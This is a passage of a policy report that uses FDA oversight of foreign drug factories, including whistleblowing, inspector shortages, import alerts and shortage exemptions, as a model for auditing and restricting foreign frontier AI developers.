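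Random assignment and repeat checks would be harder for AI audits than for measurements of chimney smoke. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. With so few organizations, there would be little choice in a random draw, and the team repeating an audit might be former colleagues of the first team. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether managers had pressed staff to approve a release. Repeat checks would work best for things that auditors can count, such as test results and the number of people with access to the weights.

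If the Chinese government assigned auditors to DeepSeek, they would depend on a government that wants the company to succeed, even if they didn't depend on DeepSeek itself. American officials might not trust their findings. One solution is for each government to appoint half of the team and let either half repeat the other's tests. The joint team would probably have to work in China, because Chinese law requires official approval before important data leaves the country. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release.

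### Whistleblowers

The FDA had already inspected Paonta Sahib when Thakur contacted the agency, but it learned of the wider fraud from him. Baker told the senators that the agency works with whistleblowers around the world almost every day or week.

A tip is seldom enough by itself. Thakur's first messages, for example, got no reply. Regulators could not tell an honest insider from a rival or an angry former employee until they checked the details. Thakur could tell investigators what to look for, and the investigators could collect evidence that would stand up in court. An AI regulator would need both insiders and investigators, so it would need a secure way for employees to report problems and staff who understand what they are reading.

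Thakur, an American citizen living in India, had more protection than most people in his position, but he still feared for his family and paid for a round-the-clock guard outside his home. He found a lawyer only in March 2007, more than a year and a half after he first wrote to the FDA. The lawyer helped him bring a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the US government and keep part of what the government recovers. Thakur received about $48.6 million.

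American law could reward Thakur, but it could not prevent retaliation in India. In his 2026 testimony, he described another whistleblower, who exposed fraud at an Indian company that ran drug trials. European regulators cancelled approvals for more than 700 generic drugs that relied on the company's data, and the local government later jailed the whistleblower.

An engineer in Hangzhou who sent a developer's incident logs to Washington could face prosecution under China's espionage law. An American engineer who sent similar files to Brussels might face a lawsuit over trade secrets. A foreign regulator can keep an informant's name secret, pay a reward and perhaps offer a visa. When a description of where to look is enough, it can ask for that instead of documents, which are riskier to send. The False Claims Act could reward an informant only if the developer had defrauded the US government,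 for example by selling it a model with false safety claims. A law on AI audits could offer rewards in more cases and fund them from fines.

AI may also mean fewer whistleblowers. Ranbaxy's fraud required many people, and everyone who backdated a form was a possible witness. A manager with a capable AI model could produce thousands of consistent test transcripts in an afternoon without telling anyone. Regulators would have fewer insiders to hear from and more reason to collect hashes and outside copies during the work.

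Thakur says he knows of only one Indian drug company besides Ranbaxy that has paid a fine for misconduct involving its records in two decades. It paid $50 million for destroying quality records. In 2023 the FDA warned another Indian company, Intas, about altered defect counts. Thakur wants someone within reach of American courts to answer for a foreign company's records, so he suggests that each foreign manufacturer have an officer living in the United States who is accountable for the quality of its drugs. A similar rule for AI would give one person at each foreign developer a strong reason to check the records before signing for them. That officer would need the power to inspect the company's headquarters, or they would only be signing for what headquarters had told them.

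## The number and skill of inspectors

The FDA is short of investigators with the time and experience to search a laboratory's computers for deleted results. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) describes three groups who inspect drug plants. The largest has about 230 posts in the United States and mainly inspects American plants, but it also made about 72 percent of foreign inspections in 2019. The second, also based in the United States, has 21 posts and specializes in foreign inspections. The third has 16 posts, split between the FDA's offices in India and China.

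### Hiring and departures

From October 2021 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its largest group of investigators and lost the same number. By June 2024, four of the seven drug investigator posts in India and seven of the nine in China were empty. That left five resident drug investigators in the two countries for almost 1,100 plants. There had been 12 in 2019, according to RAPS's *Foreign drug inspections decline*.

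New recruits typically need two to three years before they can inspect foreign plants alone, and in June 2024, 36 percent of the largest group had not reached that point. If a beginner immediately replaces an investigator who visits 9 to 12 foreign plants a year, the number of staff stays the same, but the FDA loses 18 to 36 foreign visits before the beginner can travel alone. It also loses the time a colleague spends training the beginner.

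Posts abroad are even harder to fill, because candidates must already have experience with foreign inspections. Once the FDA has chosen someone, security clearance, medical clearance and other preparations can take another 9 to 12 months, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Looks East* (2026).

GAO found that of the 105 investigators who left their positions, 61 percent moved to another job at the FDA, 29 percent left the agency and 10 percent retired. FDA officials named travel as the main reason. Investigators spend 25 to 75 percent of their time away from home. One set out on a Thursday and traveled 41 hours to reach a plant in China for a Monday inspection. Another described being assaulted on a foreign trip. An investigator who visits three plants in three weeks may have to submit the first report before flying home.

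Pay also matters, but only for some investigators. At least 29 percent of those who transferred to other FDA centers got a raise, averaging 30 percent, while at least 42 percent moved at the same salary. The FDA has begun to offer investigators higher maximum salaries, which may keep some who would otherwise leave for a raise. Those who took desk jobs at the same pay probably wanted to be at home more.

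When GAO reported in 2024, the FDA had plans to improve pay and training but none that would fully address travel and workload. Officials feared that sending each investigator on fewer trips would mean fewer inspections. But heavy travel also drives investigators out, leaving their colleagues to travel more. Miller and Zeta acknowledged in August 2026 that growing travel demands can limit the number of inspections. They promised faster training and better career paths but set no limit on travel.

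### After the cuts of 2025

The FDA lost many more staff in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement offers. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). That figure covers the whole agency, so it is only weak evidence of a shortage of drug inspectors.

Sweeney counted 210 investigators for human and animal drugs in October 2025, including 20 in the foreign cadre but apparently not the staff who live abroad. In March 2026, Eglovitch reported, Sweeney put the number at just over 200 and said the agency expected to add 45 or more over the next year or so. The agency was already trying to hire 50 in 2019. The largest group of investigators lost 22 percent of its members in both fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023. At that rate, the FDA would need 44 recruits a year just to maintain a workforce of 200.

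The cuts seem to have affected food inspections more than drug inspections. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reports that inspections of foreign food plants fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2011, apart from the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed the loss of staff. Surveillance and for-cause inspections of foreign drug plants rose slightly, from 540 in fiscal 2024 to 546 in fiscal 2025, while those of domestic plants rose from 432 to 702, according to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*.

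The number of inspections can also rise because each one is shorter. The FDA has been testing one-day inspections. *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Michael Rogers, who worked in FDA inspections for almost 35 years, and other officials don't consider them equal to ordinary inspections, in which investigators may need a week or longer to gather evidence of serious violations.

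Arguments about drug inspections sometimes use figures for food inspections. Flynn (2026), in *Today's Topic*, writes that the FDA averaged 917 foreign inspections a year from 2018 to 2023, against a target of 19,200. Thakur's 2026 testimony on drug safety cites a January 2025 GAO finding about missed inspection targets. This appears to be the same finding and to concern food. The law sets no target number for foreign drug inspections.

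### The interval between visits

Dividing the number of plants by the number of visits in a year gives the rough average number of years between visits. The table uses GAO's figures for fiscal 2023 and the FDA's for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2024, *Somewhere in Time* (Claud and Schwartz, 2025) gives the share of sites in India and China that the FDA inspected, which the table converts to years between visits.

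| | Fiscal 2023, all visits | Fiscal 2024, share of sites inspected | Fiscal 2025, surveillance and for-cause visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| China | 5.4 years | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| All foreign | 4.5 years | – | 4.7 years |
| United States | 4.5 years | – | 4.8 years |

The interval in China has fallen by more than half, even though the 2025 figure leaves out preapproval visits. It fell partly because the FDA took sites that no longer supplied the American market off its list, and its count for China went from 487 to about 409. With the old count, the interval in fiscal 2025 would have been 3.0 years. The American figures for 2023 and 2025 are not comparable, because the FDA added about 1,700 makers of medical gases, such as oxygen, to its list.

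Few plants wait the average time between visits. Suppose a country has 100 plants and the FDA makes 22 visits a year, an average of one visit per plant every 4.5 years. If it visits the 12 riskiest plants every year, it has 10 visits left for the other 88, which would wait almost nine years. To keep every plant within the five-year limit, it needs at least 20 visits a year, which leaves only two for extra visits to the riskiest plants. Some of the 22 will be preapproval visits, from which the FDA may learn about one new product but little about the rest of the plant.

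New plants add to the work because the FDA has no inspection history to help it judge their risk. Slides by Smith and Ham (2025), from the FDA's India office, show that the catalog for fiscal 2024 listed 477 Chinese sites, only 271 of which had been listed five years earlier.

Sweeney said in March 2026 that the FDA had not been able to make surveillance visits every two years. Inspecting the 2,763 foreign plants on GAO's list that often would take about 1,380 visits a year. If each investigator made 9 to 12 visits a year, the FDA would need 115 to 154 investigators who did only foreign inspections, or twice as many if they worked in pairs.

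### When visits stopped

Inspection results can worsen when the interval between inspections grows, as they did during the pandemic. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues studied inspections from 2012 through 2022 for the journal *Health Affairs*. According to Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, the share of inspections that received the worst grade roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021, from 14 percent for domestic inspections and 9 percent for foreign ones.

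Most of that rise may not be due to factories getting worse, because the plants that the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a record of bad practices as those it did not inspect. But Cuddy and colleagues also found that plants followed the rules less well the longer they went without an inspection, which fits the idea that companies relax when they stop expecting a visit. This is a correlation, and they did not measure whether the drugs became worse or harmed anyone.

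With fewer inspections, the FDA probably also failed to visit many seriously deficient plants. According to GAO's figures, it gave its worst grade to 13 percent of 1,671 inspections in fiscal 2019, or about 217, and to 30 percent of 365 inspections in fiscal 2021, or about 110. It is unlikely that half the seriously deficient plants had reformed in two years.

### Working from a distance

The FDA replaced some of the missing visits with reviews of records it requested from companies. It conducted nearly 600 of these reviews in fiscal 2021 to gather information that investigators would normally collect at the plant. The reviews saved travel but little working time, because they took about as long as an inspection and mostly the same investigators did them. Some companies sent the wrong documents or far too many. All ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed preferred to visit in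 person, except in limited cases such as a new application from a company with a good record.

Records requests work better than inspections when the FDA has a narrow question for many companies. After contaminated cough syrups and similar medicines killed more than 300 people outside the United States, mostly young children, the FDA sent about 170 requests to find out whether manufacturers were testing for the poison. Visiting all those plants would have taken much longer.

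The FDA also tried inspecting by live video, but only nine times from fiscal 2021 through 2023. Staff had to work at night to match factory hours in Asia, and thick walls and machinery interfered with the connection. The company also held the camera, so investigators couldn't look into the next room on their own, as they can at the plant. The FDA can penalize a company that refuses to let an investigator at the plant take a photograph, but not one that declines to turn the camera during a video call.

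Other regulators' inspections help the FDA mainly in Europe. In fiscal 2025 the FDA accepted 392 routine drug inspections by foreign regulators, none of them in China or India, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. GAO found that European regulators inspect fewer plants in those two countries than the FDA does, and plants there more often make drugs for Europe and America on separate lines or in separate buildings, so the FDA learns little about one building from a European report on the other. One drawback of the agreements is that FDA investigators now make fewer trips to Europe, so a larger share of their trips are long ones to India and China.

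### Differences between inspectors

A larger inspectorate would still miss problems that its inspectors lacked the skill to recognize. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services examined 132 foreign for-cause inspections from 2016 to 2019. Its report, *The Food and Drug Administration's Foreign For-Cause Drug Inspection Program* (2022), found that two lead investigators had not completed the required training before they inspected. Records did not show whether six others had. Supervisors did not have to check whether investigators had completed the training, and the FDA said it had misplaced some records when offices moved.

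In June 2024 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published a comparison of FDA investigators who had made at least ten inspections in either India or China between January 2014 and April 2024. Sixteen found problems in every inspection they made in India, more than 325 in total. Two others found none in a combined 24 inspections there. As a benchmark, the committee picked three investigators with a reputation for thoroughness. The share of their inspections with no reported problems was at most 9.5 percent in India and 11.4 percent in China.

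Luck is unlikely to explain results this far apart. FDA investigators found problems in about two-thirds of foreign inspections from fiscal 2018 through 2020. At that rate, the chance of 24 clean inspections in a row is less than one in 100 billion. Even if four-fifths of the plants had been clean, the chance would be only about one in 200. But the committee picked out the most extreme investigators after seeing the results, which makes a long run of clean inspections somewhat less surprising.

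The investigators may have visited very different plants. An investigator who follows up on complaints will find more problems than one who visits well-run companies before a drug approval. The committee's letter does not adjust for the type of visit or the plant's history, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gap comes from these differences.

Skill and thoroughness probably account for part of the rest. But one investigator found no problems in 20 of 23 inspections in China, while finding problems in almost half of their American inspections over the same period. A general lack of skill would have shown up in both countries. The investigator may have been able to find problems in an American plant but not in one that had 12 weeks' warning, kept its records in Chinese and supplied the interpreter. They may also have gone easier on foreign companies, or visited better plants in China.

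The committee considered the possibility of bribery or fraud and cited earlier reports that manufacturers had tried to bribe inspectors. It did not identify an inspector who took a bribe. A low rate of findings is a reason to look into an inspector's work, but an honest one who is new or rushed could have the same rate as a corrupt one.

The FDA could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning investigators to similar plants and sending a second team, unannounced, to repeat some visits. The engineering colleges in Gujarat used a similar method to check pollution auditors. Cuddy and colleagues want more staff partly so that investigators can rotate, because an investigator who returns to the same plant may become complacent.

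Differences between inspectors also make national averages hard to interpret. In fiscal 2025, 8 percent of inspections in China received the worst grade, compared with 21.6 percent in the United States. A few years earlier, serious problems had been more common in China. Chinese plants may have improved, the FDA may have chosen different ones to visit, or less experienced investigators may have missed more problems.

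### Fewer sites, scarcer experts

An AI inspectorate would have far fewer places to visit than the FDA does. There are perhaps ten or twenty frontier developers, many in a handful of cities. Inspectors from Brussels or Delhi could cover both OpenAI and Anthropic from one office in San Francisco. If they were willing to live abroad, they could avoid most of the travel that drives investigators out of the FDA.

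Finding qualified people would be harder. AI inspectors need to design tests of models, search large computer systems and judge whether security would stop a capable thief. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred full-time specialists, and developers also want to hire them. FDA investigators who leave mostly take other government jobs, but an AI inspector might leave to join the company under inspection. An inspector who hopes for such a job could soften the findings.

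AI inspectors' skills would also go out of date faster. As Sexton notes, developers release frontier models every few months. An FDA recruit who spends three years in training can still use most of what they learned in the first year, but an AI inspector would need continual retraining, preferably with access to the newest models.

Current budgets are small for this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a $15 million budget, which Sexton wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million a year. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $15 million would pay for 25 to 50 limited audits, or at most 15 moderate ones, if CAISI spent it on nothing else. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models.

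Reading a developer's logs remotely would save inspectors from flying, but the FDA's experience with records suggests it would not save much expert time. AI agents might save more, since an agent could search millions of log entries overnight and pick out 50 for an inspector to examine. Inspectors would still have to test how often the agent missed something important.

### Resident teams at ten developers

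A government that wanted inspectors at ten developers all year might need eight people at each site: two to test models, two to check security, two to search records, one to interview staff and one to lead. It would have to employ ten per site, or 100 in all, to cover holidays, illness and training. Another 30 at headquarters could repeat tests and compare findings between sites.

If 22 percent of these 130 left each year, as at the FDA, the government would need about 29 replacements annually. If training took two years, about 57 people would be in training at any time, bringing the total to about 187. At an assumed $400,000 per person for pay, housing, travel and secure equipment, the program would cost about $75 million a year.

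Sexton's proposed budget would cover that. Finding the people would be harder, because the program would need nearly as many inspectors for ten companies as the FDA has in the United States for thousands of drug plants. It would also employ a large share of the world's few hundred specialists. If the United States, the European Union and China each set up such a program, there would not be enough specialists for all three.

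Regular visits would take fewer people than keeping resident inspectors at every developer. Reviewing each of the ten developers twice a year would mean 20 reviews. If a team spends four weeks on site and four weeks preparing and writing, it can complete six reviews a year, so four teams would be enough. With cover for absences, the teams would need 40 people and about $16 million, roughly CAISI's present budget, before the cost of training replacements. The inspectors would be at each developer for only eight weeks of the year. A government could also put resident inspectors at the two or three developers that worry it most and visit the others.

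Resident posts in China might stay empty even with enough money to fund them, as most of the FDA's posts there did in 2024. AI inspectors would have more to fear from China's security laws than drug inspectors do, because they would handle more sensitive information. Fewer people who read Chinese would have the skills for AI inspections than for drug inspections. A treaty could offer inspectors legal protection, but they would have to trust it enough to move to China.

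If one team inspects each of ten developers, a clean report could mean either that the company is careful or that the team is weak. The House committee could compare FDA investigators because they had made hundreds of inspections, but ten AI teams would produce too few results to compare. The government could instead test every team on the same set of realistic company records with 20 problems planted in them. If one team found 17 and another found 6, the second would need more training before inspecting a real developer. Repeating the test each year with new problems would show whether the inspectors were keeping up with the technology.

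## Import alerts and what a border can stop

When inspectors find serious violations at a foreign factory, the FDA cannot close it, but it can keep the factory's drugs out of the United States. An import alert does this for months or years without anyone having to examine each shipment.

### How a factory gets on and off the list

According to FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* (2026), the agency may add a factory to the alert's public "red list" after its own inspection, a remote review of records, or an inspection by a foreign regulator with which it has an agreement. For human drugs, the FDA's drug center first evaluates the evidence case by case. The list gives each company's name and address and the products covered, often everything the factory makes.

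When a shipment from a listed factory reaches the border, FDA staff may detain it without examining it. The charge is that the factory's methods "do not appear to conform" to GMP, so the importer can't answer it by saying that the tablets are fine. To get the shipment released, the importer has to send documents showing that the factory has corrected the violations affecting that product. If the FDA refuses the shipment, the importer generally has 90 days to export or destroy it.

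Even if the FDA releases one shipment, the factory stays on the import alert list. To be removed, the company must convince the FDA that future shipments will comply, for example with a letter describing its corrections and evidence that it made them. If the FDA has also sent a warning letter or held a formal meeting with the company, it will generally inspect the factory again before removing it. The company cannot rely on a routine inspection for this, because the FDA does not schedule them for factories under import alert.

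Import Alert 66-40 covers factories that break the GMP rules. Drug makers that refuse an inspection go on a separate list, Import Alert 66-79, whose current version also covers those that refuse a mandatory request for records (FDA, 2026). Food companies that refuse inspection have their own list, Import Alert 99-32. The food law also applies when a foreign government refuses to allow the inspection, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *FDA Guidance on Refusal of Inspection by Foreign Food Establishments or Governments*. The drug rule does not cover refusals by governments. An AI law that copied the food rule could exclude a developer whose government denied visas to auditors, even if the developer was willing to admit them.

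The FDA has several other ways to respond to a bad factory, and they have different effects.

| Response | Effect | What the FDA needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | Asks the company to correct violations; shipments can continue | Evidence of significant violations |
| Import alert | Stops future shipments at the border | The appearance of a violation |
| Recall | Removes drugs already on sale | Usually the company's cooperation |
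| Criminal case | Can lead to fines or prison | Proof beyond reasonable doubt in an American court |

FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes warning letters as a principal tool for achieving voluntary compliance, not as final agency actions. The office sent 314 in 2025, including more than 120 to manufacturers for adulterated drugs. It also classified 321 recall events covering 755 products. An import alert doesn't remove tablets already in American pharmacies, so a dangerous batch may require both an alert and a recall.

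Import alerts are well suited to foreign companies because the FDA does not have to prove that anyone was harmed or take the company to court. Ranbaxy's guilty plea, by contrast, came almost eight years after Thakur first wrote to regulators. Under an import alert, the company has to persuade the FDA, and it loses American sales until it does.

### How long it takes

The HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, measured the time from the end of a foreign for-cause inspection to an import alert. The average was 84 days for inspections between January 2016 and March 2017, based on nine alerts, and 136 days for inspections between January 2018 and March 2019, based on eight. Warning letters took longer in both periods, averaging 219 and 193 days.

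The slowest of these alerts took 248 days. Inspectors had found, among other problems, that the factory did not fully investigate complaints. The FDA waited 136 days to meet the company, which replied eight days later. The FDA judged the reply inadequate but took another 104 days to issue the alert. The factory's drugs kept entering the United States throughout. Without this case, the later average falls to 120 days, which is still longer than the earlier average.

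The FDA's yearly figures count new alerts, not how many factories are listed at one time. The agency added 75 alerts in fiscal 2024, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. About 39 percent were for sites in China and 13 percent for sites in India. RAPS (2025) reported that an FDA official put the number at 126 in fiscal 2025. The FDA register included 4,816 foreign drug establishments in September 2025. Even if every alert that year had concerned a different registered factory, the alerts would have affected fewer than 3 percent of them.

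Import Alert 66-40 sets no deadline for removal. In June 2026 the list still included an Australian company that the FDA had added in September 2009 and a Belgian one added in January 2011. These cases are a poor guide to the usual wait, because a company that fixes its factory in a year leaves the list, while one that has given up on the American market may stay on it forever. The inspector general's figures on return visits are a better guide, although they leave out factories under import alert. In the later period, the FDA took an average of 460 days to return to six factories with the worst grade. A listed factory that waits as long for its inspection will lose more than a year of American sales after it has fixed the problem.

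About 65 percent of the alerts in fiscal 2024 were for makers of over-the-counter drugs. The red list includes an aloe company in Aruba and an Australian company whose mud masks the FDA sometimes counts as drugs. Few patients would notice if these products disappeared. Excluding a factory that makes an important hospital drug is harder, and the FDA sometimes exempts drugs in short supply.

### Ingredients inside other companies' drugs

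Border staff can apply the red list only if they know which plants made a drug and its ingredients. If a German company's tablets contain an ingredient from a listed Chinese plant, staff who check only the German company's name will not find a match.

In July 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to make unregistered ingredient makers easier to find. The proposed rule, *Drug Establishment Registration and Drug Listing Requirements* (2026), would state explicitly that an ingredient maker must register even if it sells only to other foreign factories, as long as the finished drug goes to the United States. Congress clarified this duty in a 2022 law, but many foreign ingredient makers have not registered. The FDA accepted comments until September 11.

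The proposal puts pressure on the ingredient maker through its customer. If the Chinese plant is not registered, the FDA will consider the German tablets misbranded along with the ingredient, and it can refuse the tablets at the border. The German company therefore has good reason to check its supplier's registration before shipping. It can register the plant itself only if the plant has made it an authorized agent. The FDA acknowledges that some ingredient makers do not know where their customers sell the finished drugs, so a plant could break the rule without realizing it.

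The FDA estimates that about 1,313 foreign companies would file 1,625 new registrations and list 24,550 drugs. If each registration is for one plant, the foreign register would grow by about a third. That would help the FDA trace ingredients, but a registration form contains no evidence about a plant's quality. The FDA would still have to inspect the new plants, and it is already short of investigators. GAO has noted that the agency already uses import alerts for plants that ship directly to the United States without registering properly.

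For the ingredients of popular weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide, the FDA now uses a "green list" instead. The list lets through ingredients from makers that comply with FDA rules and is meant to stop those from unverified foreign sources. A green list blocks unknown plants, which can get past a red list because nobody has added them. But new, honest manufacturers also have to wait until the FDA has checked them.

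### A border for AI

Customs officers cannot detain a model that arrives over the internet. But most people who use a foreign model depend on a company in their own country, such as an app store, a payment processor or a cloud provider. A government can give orders to these companies even if the developer ignores its orders.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reviews American laws that the government might use to track and license advanced AI. It concludes that a comprehensive system would almost certainly need new legislation, although existing laws could support parts of it. It lists export control among the powers most likely to see further use, but export control is a poor way to keep a foreign model out. In January 2025 the United States restricted exports to Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, which made it harder for Zhipu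 to buy American technology but did not forbid Americans to use its models. Six months later Zhipu published the weights of a new model, GLM-4.5, which Americans could download.

### App stores

Apple and Google can remove an app from a country's store within hours, and several governments have used this against DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, though the app had already disappeared from the Italian stores by then.

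The Italian case resembles the alert for drug makers that refuse to send records, because the authority acted on a poor answer and did not have to show that anyone had been harmed. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, once DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. During the suspension, South Koreans could still use DeepSeek's website, and those who already had the app could keep using it.

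Both regulators relied on privacy law, which would not help against a developer that protects personal data but refuses to show its safety tests. A 2024 US law penalizes app stores and web hosts for distributing certain apps controlled by foreign adversaries. Congress wrote it with TikTok in mind, and its general provisions concern apps on which users share content, so it would be hard to apply to an ordinary chatbot. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but the president then repeatedly postponed enforcing it against TikTok. The FDA can also choose whether to detain a shipment, but an import alert affects one factory, while a ban on a popular app can anger millions of voters.

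### Paid connections

A government could forbid businesses from paying for connections to a foreign model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose broad sanctions during a declared emergency, and Bullock and colleagues list it as a power that the government already uses and might use further.

The Commerce Department has used rules based on this law to exclude foreign software. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The department had to prove only that the Russian government's potential influence over Kaspersky created an unacceptable risk, not that the company had harmed a customer. It could try a similar argument against a Chinese developer that refused an audit. A ban on paid connections to the developer's models would take effect faster than a ban on antivirus software, because customers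 would have no copy to keep using.

The emergency law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody knows whether courts would treat a chatbot's answers the same way, or how far trade agreements limit such bans. The European Commission's power over general-purpose AI is clearer because the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But if the developer has no office or assets in Europe, the Commission may need help from companies that do.

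A customer could evade a ban by paying a company in a third country to pass the customer's questions on to the banned model. This is the same problem as with the German tablets. The customer might not know which model produced the answers unless the law required resellers to disclose it.

### Models on domestic cloud services

Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Customers who used it there sent their prompts to Microsoft or Amazon rather than to DeepSeek. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's own app, partly because of concerns about data going to China.

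Microsoft could reasonably make this distinction, because hosting the model domestically removes much of the privacy risk. It does not remove risks that come from the model itself, such as the risk that it will help with cyberattacks. A regulator worried about untested models would therefore need to regulate domestic hosts too, which a ban based on data transfers would not cover.

These hosts are probably the nearest thing to a customs post for AI. There are only a few large ones, they keep records of the models they offer, and American courts can enforce orders against them. The legal power is less certain. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a host that made false claims about a model's safety, but Bullock and colleagues thought the agency was unlikely to use its powers for licensing. They also mention an emergency power to shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers,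 but consider it unlikely to be used for AI. A law written for this purpose would be safer than stretching either power.

Customers could get around an order by renting ordinary cloud computers and installing the model themselves, since the cloud provider would not normally look inside the files. A company could also modify a banned model and rename it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censorship suppresses. If the government had banned R1 by name, it would have been unclear whether the ban covered R1 1776.

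The FDA's proposal suggests a way to handle modified models. A finished drug is illegal to import if its ingredient maker has not registered, and an AI law could exclude a product if the developer of its underlying model has refused an audit. Companies would have to declare which model they had built on. Perplexity did so, but another company might hide the model it used, and a regulator would need technical tests or an insider to find out.

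### Government purchasing

A government needs the least new law to control what its own staff use. Texas banned DeepSeek on state employees' government devices in January 2025, and Australia removed it from federal government systems a few days later. Bullock and colleagues thought conditions on federal contracts were reasonably likely to play a part in overseeing AI, and that the government might be able to attach them to grants as well.

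A 2018 law generally forbids federal agencies to contract with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. A similar rule for AI models would make a large contractor choose between using an unaudited model and keeping its federal business. A company with no government customers could ignore the rule. Contractors might break it by accident if a supplier had built an unaudited model into its software without telling them.

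Texas banned DeepSeek because of its links to the Chinese government and Communist Party. DeepSeek cannot get such a ban lifted by improving its tests or admitting auditors, whereas a drug factory can leave the red list by fixing its violations. If a government wants to use purchasing to get auditors into foreign laboratories, it has to give banned developers a way to get their bans lifted.

### Downloaded weights

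The fastest import alert in the inspector general's sample came six days after the inspection. People can download thousands of copies of a popular open-weight model in that time. An American regulator could order Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing models, to remove the files, but people could still get them from Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or from one another.

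Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have gone further and banned the import of AI technology developed in China. It has not become law. To enforce it against ordinary users, the government would have to find out who had downloaded model weights, which look like any other file on a private computer. A ban on publishing or downloading weights would probably also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

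A late order could still reduce use of a model. Suppose 5,000 American organizations have copies of a Chinese model whose developer refuses an audit. Fifty of them run it as a service for other people and answer 80 percent of the questions Americans put to it. An order against those fifty would affect 1 percent of the copies but most of the use. Some of their customers would switch to an audited model. Others would download their own copies, so the number of copies could rise.

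The other 4,950 organizations would keep a working model. When the United States banned Kaspersky, people who had already installed its software could legally go on using it, but the company had to stop sending them updates, without which antivirus software quickly becomes less useful. A model keeps working without updates, although a business that relied on one from 2025 would soon fall behind competitors with newer ones. A criminal who had found that the old model helped with a particular kind of cyberattack would not need a newer version.

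## Exemptions for drugs in short supply

The FDA may exempt a drug from a factory's import alert if blocking it could leave American patients without a drug they need. The factory can then keep shipping that drug to the United States, so the company avoids part of the penalty.

### Sun Pharma's plant at Halol

Sun Pharma, an Indian company, is one of the largest suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. In September 2014, FDA inspectors at its plant in Halol, in western India, saw water dripping from the ceiling into buckets in a sterile manufacturing area. Sun pledged $218 million for improvements. The FDA sent a warning letter in December 2015 but did not stop the plant's drugs from entering the United States, and inspectors found more problems in 2016, 2018 and 2019. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reports that after an especially alarming inspection in December 2019, the FDA's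 drug shortage staff contacted Sun to make sure it would keep making doxorubicin, a cancer drug.

Three investigators arrived unannounced on April 26, 2022, and stayed for two weeks. They found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and records showing that "blackish" vials had gone to the United States. Some quality tests were more than six months late. In a letter on December 7, the FDA put the plant under an import alert but exempted 14 drugs from it, including treatments for cancer, epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and heart conditions.

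In that letter, the FDA (2022) recommended that Sun test every exempted batch three times and have an independent reviewer certify it after checking the production records and electronic data. If a batch failed a test, Sun could still ship it as long as the reviewer found the drug unaffected and the FDA was notified first. For each injectable, Sun had to commit to three practice runs with a nutrient broth in which any bacteria would grow. The agency has since described the extra testing as a requirement, though the letter only recommended it.

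The FDA did not return to Halol until June 2025, two and a half years after the ban, according to ProPublica. Inspectors found that the plant had not traced the source of bacteria in test vials or dealt with damaged equipment that had shed metal into drugs. Liquid was again dripping through the ceiling. Sun could still ship five exempted drugs then, and a person familiar with the inspection said some of the findings involved those drugs. Outsiders cannot check this because the FDA blacked out the drugs' names in the report. The agency gave the plant its worst grade and kept the import alert in place, as Singh reported in *Sun Pharma's Halol plant gets OAI classification from US FDA inspection*. Sun says it has upgraded the plant and tests its drugs to verify they are safe.

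### ProPublica's totals

Between 2013 and 2025, the FDA exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients made at more than 20 banned factories, nearly all of them in India, according to ProPublica. The agency had no comprehensive list, so reporters reconstructed one from old versions of the import alert. They may have missed some exemptions, and they counted a drug again if the FDA had exempted it at a second factory or in a second form, such as a tablet and an injection.

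The reporters found more than 600 complaints in the FDA's files about exempted drugs from Halol and two factories owned by another Indian company, Intas. The complaints mention about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. They do not prove that the drugs caused any of these, because the FDA does not verify such reports, sick people often get worse for other reasons, and some patients made similar complaints about the same drugs from other manufacturers. Finding out whether the exempted drugs were more dangerous would require comparing their rate of complaints per patient with the rate for the same drugs from factories in good standing. The FDA did not routinely look for such patterns among exempted drugs.

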